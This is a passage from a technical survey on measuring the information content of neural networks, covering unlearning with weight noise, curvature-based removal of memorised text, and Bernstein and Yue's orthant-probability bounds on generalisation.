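The noise removed a whole class while only modestly reducing performance on the others. High error on the removed class is weak evidence that the information is gone, because deleting the class from the final layer also gives 100% error on it while leaving the rest of the network intact. A better test is how quickly the network relearns the class. Golatkar and colleagues found that networks relearned it quickly after such a deletion but took longer after either kind of noise, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the class. Much of the information specific to a class seems to be in weights that the network doesn't need for recognizing the other classes.

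Information about individual images was harder to isolate. Fisher noise brought the error on the 100 chosen images close to the target, but the network also got 8% of the other training images wrong. Variational noise reduced accuracy slightly more on the other images than on the chosen ones.

The upper bound on the remaining information is also very loose. For the 100 images, it was about 33,000 nats with Fisher noise, although specifying their labels takes only 230 nats. For the whole class, it was about 458,000 nats. In a small logistic regression problem, less than one nat remained. The method also assumes that training with and without the chosen images leads to similar weights. Golatkar and colleagues made this more likely by pretraining on other data, but the bound does not cover information about that data.

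*Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) uses such noise to counter primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement-learning systems to depend too much on their earliest experience. These systems often have an "actor" network, which chooses actions, and a "critic" network, which estimates how good they are. Adding noise only to the critic gave higher average returns than adding it to both networks in six of ten simulated tasks, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

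### Separating memorised text from general ability

Golatkar and colleagues' method requires a list of the images to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorised content from language models and vision transformers without such a list. They sorted directions in weight space by the average curvature of the loss and deleted the flattest ones.

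This seems to conflict with earlier studies, which found sharp curvature around memorised examples. Both findings can hold because each memorised example depends on its own few directions. Suppose only one example in 10,000 depends on a certain direction, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature in that direction over all the examples is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every example. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions largely cancel in the average, but "are diluted" would be more accurate, since Fisher curvature is never negative.

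A direction that is flat in this sense still holds information. Summed over all 10,000 examples, the two curvatures are 100 and 10,000. With β = 1 on the summed loss, a weight of 0.5 tolerates noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so it holds 1.9 and 4.2 nats respectively. Many rarely used directions could together hold a lot of information.

Sharp curvature around a single example is an imperfect sign of memorisation. Two papers show this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Both measure curvature with respect to the image instead of the weights. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) finds high curvature wherever the data allow little variation, so it subtracts the curvature of a less closely fitted model to isolate overfitting. In *Loss Curvature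 as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a gap between training and validation curvature marks when the model overall starts to memorise, but curvature does not reflect how many copies of an individual image the training data contain.

Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature in a large model using K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Fisher matrix from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the activations entering the layer vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its output. They calculated both for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They edited two weight matrices in each of three of the model's 32 layers. They rewrote each of these matrices as a sum of components, kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

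To test memorisation, they gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous historical quotes, and compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. The table shows the percentage of passages recited exactly, or of questions answered correctly.

| | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
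|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Neither method had used the quotes as examples. The edit suppressed far more of them than the other method did, but it also did more damage to arithmetic and to the recall of facts from memory. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The damage was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The average loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.18 nats per token.

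Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised its arithmetic or calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, since either would look flat on average. The edit therefore separates what the model uses widely from what it uses rarely, which only partly matches the difference between general ability and memorisation. The ranking also depends on the text used to compute the average, and a sample full of arithmetic would probably make the directions used for arithmetic steeper.

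The results were clearer in a vision transformer with 86 million weights, because the researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels and so knew exactly what it had memorised. After they removed the flat directions, the model gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

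Curvature may not be essential to the effect in language models. A simpler edit, which deletes the smallest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, did almost as well on the 7-billion-weight model, which still recited 3.0% of the training text and 17.5% of the quotes. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer and on quotes in a 1-billion-weight model, which still recited 27.7% of them after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one. Both edits needed some known memorised text to choose which layers to change.

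Stopping recitation by editing three layers does not show that the text was stored there, since the edit may only have interrupted its retrieval. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation after the edit rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

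## How do Bernstein and Yue calculate information content?

Achille and colleagues start from one trained network and measure how much noise its weights tolerate. Bernstein and Yue start from the training set and work out how rarely a network with random weights would fit it. Their *version space* V is the set of all weight settings that classify every training example correctly. P is a probability distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing the data, such as the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. If P[V] is the probability that a random draw from P lands in the version space, the *typical information content* is

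$$\mathcal I[V]=\ln\frac{1}{P[V]}$$

If one random network in a thousand fits the data, the information content is 6.9 nats. More generally, if K of N equally likely weight settings fit, the information content is ln N − ln K. Counting the weights and their precision gives ln N, which is too high whenever more than one setting fits.

The typical information content, ln(1/P[V]), is also a KL divergence. Let Q be the distribution obtained by drawing networks from P and discarding those that make any training errors. Inside the version space, Q is 1/P[V] times as dense as P, so KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P[V]). Every other distribution over error-free networks has a larger KL divergence from P. In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the typical information content is therefore the fewest nats needed to send a noisy network with no training errors, given the code P. Like the minimum in Achille and colleagues'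 definition, it does not depend on the particular network that training finds, so the rescaling objection does not apply.

### Surprise, program length and evidence

Bernstein and Yue interpret the definition of information content in three ways. In Shannon's terms, information content is the surprise of drawing a network at random and finding that it fits the training set.

The information content also limits the length of a program that prints a typical solution. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a seed into one network after another, and the search stops at the first network that fits. Anyone with the same generator can reproduce this network from the seed and the number of draws. The expected number of draws is 1/P[V]. By Markov's inequality, the actual number exceeds a thousand times this mean with probability at most 0.1%, so with about 99.9% probability it fits into log₂(1/P[V])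 + 10 bits. Because the draws are independent, about three extra bits would be enough. The Kolmogorov complexity of a typical solution is therefore at most about its information content plus the length of the sampling program. This search is infeasible for a realistic training set, since an information content of 1,000 nats would require about 10⁴³⁴ draws.

The last interpretation is Bayesian. If P is the prior, and the likelihood is 1 for networks that fit the training labels and 0 for all others, then P[V] is the *evidence*, the probability of those labels under the prior. An architecture has high evidence if networks drawn at random from its prior often produce the training labels.

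### Why counting permutations fails

Any lower limit on P[V] gives an upper limit on the information. Bernstein and Yue first try an approach that they trace to Denker and Wittner, in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, who wanted to estimate how many functions an architecture can implement and how many examples it needs. The approach counts the reorderings of hidden units that leave a network's function unchanged. If hidden layer l has d_l units, one solution implies d₁! × d₂! × … of them, as long as no two units in a layer are identical. Dividing by the number of possible settings of W weights at w bits each gives

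$$\mathcal I[V]\;\le\; W w\ln 2-\sum_{l}\ln(d_l!)$$

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has about 1.8 million weights, which at 16 bits each come to 19.8 million nats. The permutations reduce this by about 12,000 nats. With 10,000 units in each hidden layer, the storage comes to 1.2 billion nats and the permutations reduce it by about 164,000. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, while the reduction grows only slightly faster than the width. The bound therefore goes to infinity as the network widens, much as a plain count of the weights does. Bernstein and Yue note that there may be other symmetries that are harder to count.

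### Sampling random networks

Bernstein and Yue refine the approach of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). That paper began with a network small enough to sample directly, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all were equally likely, each would have an information content of 128 bits, or 88.7 nats, and sampling would almost never produce the same function twice.

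Some functions appeared repeatedly in up to ten billion random draws of the weights. The frequency of the r-th most common function closely followed the law 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, or an information content of 4.5 nats. The frequent functions were simple in the sense that a standard compression algorithm could shorten their output tables considerably. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the largest sample could cover only about ten, so most of that range is extrapolated.

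Direct sampling is infeasible for thousands of images, so Bernstein and Yue relied on the known distribution of outputs from extremely wide random networks.

### Why the outputs become Gaussian

When a network with one hidden layer is given k inputs, its output for each input is a sum of contributions from all the hidden units. Each unit thus contributes a list of k numbers, one for each input. If the weights are independent draws with mean zero and finite variance, the lists from different units are independent draws from one distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such lists, divided by the square root of their number, approaches a joint normal distribution. The k outputs are correlated because the same weights process all the inputs.

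In a deeper network, the same argument applies to the input of each unit in the second hidden layer. In the limit, these units are also independent of one another, because jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent. Their activations therefore satisfy the conditions for the next layer, and the argument repeats up to the output.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Radford Neal's 1994 thesis described how neural networks with random weights approach a Gaussian process as they become wider. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derives the exact equivalence for infinitely wide deep networks, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) shows that fully connected deep networks converge to a Gaussian process under broad conditions as their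 width grows. All of these results are for random weights and involve no training.

Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation on ten images of handwritten digits. They drew ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how often each labelling of the images appeared. The frequencies agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process.

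### The correlation between two outputs

A joint normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix Σ, which has one row and one column for each training input. Bernstein and Yue calculate Σ for fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of weights, one output and no biases. They scale the inputs to equal length and multiply each ReLU by √2 to make up for the half of its inputs that it sets to zero. Every output then has variance 1, so the entries of Σ are correlations.

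Let t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each hidden layer changes the correlation from t to

$$h(t)=\frac1\pi\left[\sqrt{1-t^2}+t\,(\pi-\arccos t)\right]$$

so the correlation between the outputs is the result of applying h to t a total of L − 1 times. For inputs at right angles, one hidden layer gives h(0) = 1/π, or 0.318. A second gives h(0.318) = 0.494, and after six hidden layers the correlation is 0.78. Inputs that have nothing in common therefore produce increasingly similar outputs as the network gets deeper.

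Since h(−1) = 0 and h increases with t, no two outputs of such a network can have a negative correlation. The correlation after one hidden layer is zero even for an input x and its opposite, −x, because no first-layer unit is active on both.

### Information as the probability of a pattern of signs

A binary classifier of this kind answers "yes" if its output is positive and "no" if it is negative. Write the training labels as a list c of values +1 and −1. A random network fits the data if its outputs have exactly these signs, so

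$$P[V]=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)}\left[\operatorname{sign} z_1=c_1,\dots,\operatorname{sign} z_n=c_n\right]$$

An *orthant* is the region in which every coordinate has a given sign, the n-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The problem no longer involves the weights. On their code's page, *Computing the Neural Information Content*, Bernstein and Yue reduce the task to three steps: calculate the correlations, estimate the probability p of the right signs, and return ln(1/p).

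P[V] also doesn't depend on the width of P. Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies all its outputs by eight but doesn't change their signs, so P[V] stays the same. The Gaussian code of Achille and colleagues doesn't have this advantage.

For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both outputs are positive is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If ρ = 0.9, this is 0.428, so two positive labels have an information content of 0.85 nats, as do two negative labels. Each of the two ways of giving the inputs opposite labels has a probability of 0.072, or 2.63 nats. If the outputs are uncorrelated, every pair of labels has an information content of 1.39 nats. Labels that agree with the similarities the architecture produces therefore have lower information content than labels that go against them.

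This probability is harder to calculate for more inputs. Abrahamson (1964) points out in *Orthant Probabilities for the Quadrivariate Normal Distribution* that even four variables have no closed expression in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used expectation propagation, a standard approximation for such integrals, but found that it seemed to overestimate the probabilities. An overestimate makes the information content too small, so a guaranteed limit on test error based on it could be too low.

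### An exact formula and a bound

Bernstein and Yue make use of the symmetry of orthants instead. Their Lemma 1 starts from the normal density:

$$p=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^n\det\Sigma}}\int_{\operatorname{sign} z=c}e^{-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}\,dz$$

1. **Rescale.** Replace each zᵢ with (det Σ)^(1/2n) cᵢuᵢ. The right signs now correspond to positive values of every uᵢ, and the determinant in front of the integral cancels. The exponent contains the matrix M = (det Σ)^(1/n) Σ⁻¹, whose determinant is 1.
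2. **Fold.** Replace each uᵢ with |uᵢ| and integrate over the whole space. All 2ⁿ orthants then contribute equally, so dividing by 2ⁿ gives the original integral. If I is the identity matrix and v is the vector with entries cᵢ|uᵢ|, the result is an average over independent standard normal numbers uᵢ:

$$p=\frac{1}{2^n}\,\mathbb E_{u}\left[e^{-\frac12 v^\top(M-I)\,v}\right]$$

3. **Apply Jensen's inequality.** The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average of |uᵢ||uⱼ| is 1 if i = j and 2/π otherwise, which leads to

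$$p\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2^n}\exp\left[\frac n2-\left(\frac12-\frac1\pi\right)\operatorname{tr}M-\frac1\pi\,c^\top M c\right]$$

Theorem 3 takes logarithms. Let C₀ be −ln p, with p from the exact formula in the second step, and let C₁ stand for the last two terms of the bound:

$$\mathcal I[V]=C_0\;\le\;\frac n5+C_1,\qquad C_1=\left(\frac12-\frac1\pi\right)\operatorname{tr}M+\frac1\pi\,c^\top M c$$

The n/5 term is n(ln 2 − ½), or 0.193n, rounded up. To estimate C₀, one draws many random vectors u and averages the exponential, which converges to the true value with enough draws. Every draw contributes to the average because the folding gives each vector the right signs. Computing C₁ requires no sampling, only the inverse and determinant of Σ. Σ is much easier to work with than the full Fisher matrix of a large network, because it has one row per training example instead of one per weight.

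For the two inputs with correlation 0.9, the closed-form bound is 1.38 nats if the labels are equal and 4.01 if they are opposite, compared with exact values of 0.85 and 2.63. For equal labels, the bound is barely below the 1.39 nats for two uncorrelated outputs.

Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021) explain the excess in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*. With the exact constant in place of n/5, the bound equals the KL divergence from P of a simplified distribution Q. Under Q, every output has the right sign, but the sizes of the outputs are independent of one another. The bound exceeds the true information by the KL divergence between Q and the correct distribution. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that Q is easier to sample from and has a closed formula, while the exact probability requires an integral in n dimensions.

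This also explains why the bound gets looser for very similar inputs. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the exact information for equal labels falls from 0.85 to 0.74 nats, but the bound rises from 1.38 to 3.02. At 0.99, the two outputs are almost always nearly equal under P, so a pair of outputs with independent sizes is improbable and takes many nats to describe.

### From memorisation to a single rule

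Bernstein and Yue consider two extreme cases. The first is pure memorisation, where the outputs are uncorrelated. Each label is then an independent coin flip with an information content of ln 2, so n labels have a total of n ln 2. At the other extreme, the correlation is 1 within each class and −1 between the classes. One output then determines all the others, so half of all random networks fit the labels and the information content is ln 2 however many examples there are. Σ has no inverse in this case, so Theorem 3 does not apply, but the probability is obvious without it.

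A few cases in between also have exact solutions. The table gives the results for 10,000 training examples, half in each class.

| Correlation within a class | Correlation between classes | Exact information (nats) | Closed-form bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,931 | 7,000 |
| ½ | ½ | 6,936 | 7,004 |
| ½ | 0 | 17 | 3,820 |
| ½ | −½ | 9.2 | 3,819 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.69 | not defined |

Making all outputs similar regardless of class does not reduce the information content. But if the outputs have a correlation of ½ within each class and zero between classes, the information falls from thousands of nats to 17. Bernstein and Yue suggest that a good architecture produces strong correlations within classes and, if possible, strong negative ones between them. Their ReLU networks cannot produce negative correlations, but the table shows that this makes very little difference. With perfect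 correlation within classes and none between them, a quarter of random networks would fit the data, and the information would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

The last column shows that the closed-form bound misses almost all of the drop, which is a serious limitation. No choice of architecture or data can bring the bound much lower. Because the determinant of M is 1, its trace is at least n, so C₁ is always more than 0.18n. Adding n/5 puts the bound above 0.38 nats per label, even for data that a random network has a good chance of fitting.

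### From information to test error

The PAC-Bayes theorem becomes simple for networks without training errors. Valle Pérez and colleagues derived this special case from a bound by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, and it is Theorem 1 in Bernstein and Yue's paper. Let ε(V) be the average test error over the version space, with networks weighted according to P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

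$$\varepsilon(V)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon(V)}\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal I[V]+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

The result follows from a theorem by Langford and Seeger, who bound the KL divergence between the training and test error rates by the expression on the right, with KL(Q‖P) in place of the information. If the training error is zero, the divergence between the error rates is −ln(1 − ε), and if Q is P restricted to the version space, KL(Q‖P) is the typical information content.

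The middle expression gives the tighter guarantee. For large n, it limits the test error to 1 − e^(−𝓘/n), which is below one half only if the information is less than n ln 2, or one bit per label. A network that has memorised n random labels has an information content of exactly n ln 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. The simpler limit, 𝓘/n, gives 0.69 in this case, which is worse than guessing.

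Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the theorem to 10,000 training images from each of three datasets, with the first five classes labelled 0 and the others 1. The table shows their results for a convolutional network with four hidden layers. The last column gives the approximate information content that each bound implies.

| Dataset | Test error | Bound on test error | Implied information (nats) |
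|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 1,400 |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 6,600 |

Memorising 10,000 random labels would take 6,931 nats, so by this measure the CIFAR-10 labels contain little structure that a random network of this kind would reproduce. For a fully connected network on the same dataset, the bound was 51.8%, which implies about 7,300 nats, more than random labels would take if the network's outputs were uncorrelated. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for this network, although its actual error was 34.1%. When the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, the estimated P[V] fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bounds rose along with the test errors.

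Theorem 4 combines the PAC-Bayes theorem with the information content of infinitely wide networks:

$$\varepsilon(V)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon(V)}\;\le\;\frac{C_0+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}\;\le\;\frac{\frac n5+C_1+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

With 17 nats and 10,000 examples, C₀ gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the test error at δ = 0.01. The closed form gives a bound of 38%, or 32% in its tighter version, and can hardly go lower for any dataset. It can therefore show that typical solutions do better than guessing, but showing that their error is low requires C₀.

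The guarantee covers the average error over the version space, not the error of one particular network. Bernstein and Yue point out that a low average still means poor solutions are rare. If the average test error is 5%, at most a tenth of the version space, as measured by P, can have an error of 50% or more. Bernstein and colleagues extend the bound to a single classifier, the smoothest function that takes the values +1 and −1 on the training examples. Its error is at most e (about 2.72) times the bound on the average. The closed form cannot bring the bound on the average below about 31%, even with the exact constant, so the bound for the single classifier is always above 80%. In their experiments, it was too loose to guarantee anything.

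To apply the average to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their probability under P. They tested this on the small network with seven binary inputs by comparing each function's probability under the Gaussian process with how often training found it. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, for Adam and another variant of SGD. They could not test plain SGD because it did not reach zero training error on this task.

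## How far can the Bernstein and Yue result be trusted?

Bernstein and Yue tested their bound on three two-class versions of MNIST. The first task was to tell 0 from 1, and the second was to tell odd digits from even ones. In the third, each image's label was decided by a coin flip, so no method could beat guessing on new images.

Bernstein and Yue trained fully connected ReLU networks with two or seven layers of weights for 20 epochs, in batches of 50 images. They used the Nero optimiser, which resets the scale of the weights after every step. Training error was zero in almost every run and never above 2%, even with coin-flip labels. For each training set, they estimated the information content C₀ from 10,000 random draws and calculated the closed-form bound. They used three random seeds and set δ to 0.01.

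For seven-layer networks on the odd-even task, both bounds were well above the measured test error but better than guessing, and they followed the right trend as the training set grew. The closed-form bound cannot go below about 32%, so it must have been between 32% and 50% here. The C₀ estimates ranked the three tasks correctly by difficulty and were worse than guessing on coin flips, as they should be. They also changed in the same direction as the measured error when depth increased from two layers to seven.

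These are encouraging results on an undemanding test, since almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank the three tasks this way.

### Too few random draws

Sampling may account for some of the gap between the C₀ bound and the measured error. C₀ is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and nearly all of that average can come from draws too rare to appear in a sample of 10,000. Estimates of this kind can agree closely and still be far from the true value, so the similar values from Bernstein and Yue's three seeds, which they took as a sign of convergence, don't establish it.

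In the earlier example of 10,000 training images in two equal classes, with output correlations of ½ within each class and zero between them, the exact information content is 17 nats. The exponent in Bernstein and Yue's formula has a mean of about 3,180 and a standard deviation of about 48, so the largest of 10,000 draws is around 3,370, and that one draw dominates the average. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 3,570 nats, and repeated runs would differ by only 15 or so. With this estimate, the bound on test error is 36%, instead of the 0.3% given by the exact value.

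The mistake nearly always makes the estimated information content too high, which leaves the bounds valid. The estimate of P[V] is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it has less than a 1% chance of being more than 150 times too high, which would make the estimated information content 5 nats too low. The published bounds are therefore probably valid, but their looseness is little evidence of the true information content of the digit labels.

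### Near-copies break the closed form

The closed-form bound needs no sampling, but it loosens without limit as two inputs become more alike. For two inputs with the same label and an output correlation of ρ, it is

$$0.4+\frac{0.363}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}+\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

At ρ = 0.999, the bound is 8.5 nats and the exact value is 0.71 nats. At ρ = 0.9999, the bound is 26 nats and the exact value is 0.70 nats. As ρ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity, while the exact value approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

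A single pair like this can make the bound useless for a whole dataset. Suppose 10,000 images have uncorrelated outputs, except for one pair with the same label and a correlation of 0.999999. That pair adds about 181,000 nats to the closed form, although memorising all 10,000 labels takes only 6,931 nats. Removing near-copies avoids the problem, but in a deep network even quite different images can have highly correlated outputs.

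### What the number leaves out

The typical information content is a property of an architecture and a dataset, not of a particular trained network. Two networks that fit the same labels get the same value, even if one generalises and the other doesn't.

The method also requires exactly two classes. With ten, the correct output must exceed the nine others, and the region where it does isn't an orthant, so the folding step in the proof fails.

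The requirement of zero training error is just as hard to relax. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the version space could include every network with, for example, 95% training accuracy, but for 1,000 images that means adding up the probabilities of about 10⁸⁵ orthants. Strictly speaking, the few networks in the tests that still made training errors were outside the version space.

Dataset size is also a practical limit, because the calculation has to invert the covariance matrix Σ. At eight bytes per entry, Σ takes 20 gigabytes for 50,000 images and 8 terabytes for a million.

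The most serious omission is *feature learning*, the adaptation of hidden units to the data, which infinite width rules out. The correlation between two inputs in a hidden layer is an average over all its units. In a random network, this average differs noticeably from its expected value only if a large share of the units have unusual weights, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with width. The probability of fitting a given training set, however, settles at a nonzero value, P[V]. In the limit, therefore, the random networks that happen to fit the labels have the same hidden correlations as those that don't.

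Real networks adapt their hidden units to the data. In the experiments on critical learning periods, a network trained for too long on blurred images never developed filters for fine detail. At finite width, unusual hidden units require extra nats roughly in proportion to the width, but they may save more nats than they require by making the labels easier to fit. When a layer has 1,000 units and fitting the labels takes thousands of nats, the infinite-width calculation may therefore overstate the information a real network needs.

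Bernstein and Yue chose not to use the neural tangent kernel, an infinite-width theory of training by gradient descent, because they thought it unclear whether it captures the full power of deep networks. The same doubt can be raised about the infinite-width limit they used instead.

### Does training find typical solutions?

Even an exact value for the information content would bound only the average test error over the version space. Bernstein and Yue expect this bound to apply to any learning method that "selects somewhat typical solutions", and the result depends most on this assumption.

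One theoretical argument for the result draws on *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), which compares SGD with a Langevin process. SGD would sample weights from a Bayesian posterior if its gradient noise were isotropic (equal in all directions), constant across weight space, and at a temperature of 1. Real SGD noise is far from isotropic.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class task from different random starting weights, and stopped each one at the first epoch without training errors. They counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on a fixed test set. They then used a Gaussian process to estimate how often random networks that fit the training set would produce the same pattern.

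The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images and film reviews, and for SGD, Adam and three other SGD variants. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because most random solutions are simple, and that the optimiser makes only a second-order difference. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) also argue that generalisation can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent.

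The optimiser could still matter despite this agreement. The posterior probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, so an optimiser could double the frequency of one pattern at the expense of another without visibly weakening the correlation. That shift could still have a noticeable effect on test error. Mingard and colleagues found, for example, that changing Adam's batch size altered the probabilities, and that changing the learning rate could compensate.

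They also chose wide networks to make the Gaussian process accurate, so they tested the assumption where feature learning is probably weakest. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled finite-width networks instead, found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, compared random and trained networks without using a Gaussian process. They drew random networks until one correctly classified five MNIST images of 0s and 1s, then trained a second network of the same architecture to reproduce the first one's exact outputs on those images. Across 1,000 such pairs at each width, the average test accuracy of the random and trained networks differed significantly at some widths. They saw the same effect with other random seeds and on other two-class tasks from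 MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suggest that it comes from the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions.

Five images is a very small training set, but rejection sampling can't handle many more. If fitting the labels took 50 nats of information, it would need about 5 × 10²¹ random draws to find each network that fits. So the cleanest test is possible only when the training set rules out relatively few networks.

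Farhang and colleagues also showed that training can find very unusual solutions. They trained one network on 500 MNIST images, and another on the same 500 images plus 1,000 with random labels. Both fitted the 500 images, but the first had a test accuracy of 81% and the second 35%. With ten classes, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the extra images, so on average, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the random networks that fit the original 500 produces a given labelling. Gradient descent still found such a network, because fitting the random labels lowered the loss. Ordinary training doesn't include these labels, but the example rules out any general claim that gradient descent can reach only typical solutions.

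Bernstein and Yue trained their test networks with Nero, which, according to Farhang and colleagues, makes the weights going into each unit add up to zero. The random networks in the theorem have no such constraint. This matters because ReLU activations are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce activations with a shared positive average. Unconstrained weights pass this average on to the next layer, but weights that add up to zero cancel it. For two inputs at right angles with pixel values that average zero, the theorem gives an output correlation of 0.78 after six hidden layers, whereas the correlation is zero for wide random networks with Nero's constraint. The bound and the measured errors therefore refer to different populations of networks, and the matching trends are weaker support for the theorem than they seem.

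In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still debating the optimiser's role in generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) is a theoretical study of the question, and *Deep lifts* (2026) has the subtitle "Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer".

### From typical networks to large margins

Bernstein, Yue and Alexander Farhang later looked for the solutions that do better than average. Their main tool was the *margin*, which for a two-class network is the size of its output on a training example, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. Doubling all the weights increases the margin without changing any decision, so they divided it by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices to get the normalised margin.

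Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images in ten classes. In separate experiments they varied the scale of the starting weights, the size of the target outputs, and the normalised margin. Test accuracy rose with normalised margin, and the relationship was nearly the same in all three experiments.

However, a large margin does not guarantee good test accuracy. The networks with 81% and 35% test accuracy had very similar normalised margins on the 500 images. Farhang and colleagues even gave a network trained on random labels larger margins than one trained on true labels, as measured with a different normalisation that an earlier theory of generalisation had proposed.

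They explain the usual benefit of a large margin with a model of infinitely wide networks. Let every weight have a standard deviation proportional to σ, and keep only the random networks whose outputs on the training set are exactly +γ or −γ, with the correct signs. With L layers of weights, the output for a new input x is then normally distributed:

$$f(x)\sim\mathcal N\left(\gamma\,a(x),\;\sigma^{2L}\,b(x)\right)$$

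Neither a nor b depends on γ or σ. The mean is the smoothest function that fits the labels, where the architecture defines "smooth", and the variance is noise from the choice of network. As γ/σᴸ grows, the noise matters less, and nearly all the networks make the same predictions.

Averaging the outputs of 100 networks also reduces the noise to a tenth of a single network's. One network with ten times the normalised margin achieves the same reduction. In a seven-layer network, increasing the margin tenfold requires weights only about 28% smaller for the same outputs, because the reductions multiply across layers.

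Bernstein and colleagues tested this on the odd-even task with seven-layer networks 1,000 units wide. They trained 501 networks with small margins and took a majority vote on each test image. A single network with a large margin had nearly the same test error as the vote, and both did better than a typical small-margin network. A single classifier that approximates the vote of many is called a Bayes point machine. In his 2022 thesis, Bernstein cites the result as a reason to train wide networks to large normalised margins. The evidence at finite width comes only from MNIST.

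This work also shows why low information content isn't enough to identify a good architecture. The bound limits the error of a typical solution, but the best solution can do far better. The theory for the single best classifier can't yet explain this advantage. Its bound includes a factor of e, which comes from a result about voters by the economists Caplin and Nalebuff. It implies that at least 1/e of the solutions, or 37%, agree with the average solution on any input, so when the average solution is wrong, at least 37% of the solutions are wrong too. The bound therefore allows the average solution to have nearly three times the error of a typical one, although the average solution was clearly better in the experiments.

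How much a majority vote improves on a single solution depends on whether the solutions make the same mistakes. If every solution of one architecture misclassifies the same 30% of new images, a majority vote misclassifies those images too. If the solutions of another architecture also have an error of 30%, but a different 30% of the solutions are wrong on each image, the vote is always right. The two architectures could still have the same information content.

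## Can information content be estimated for one particular large network?

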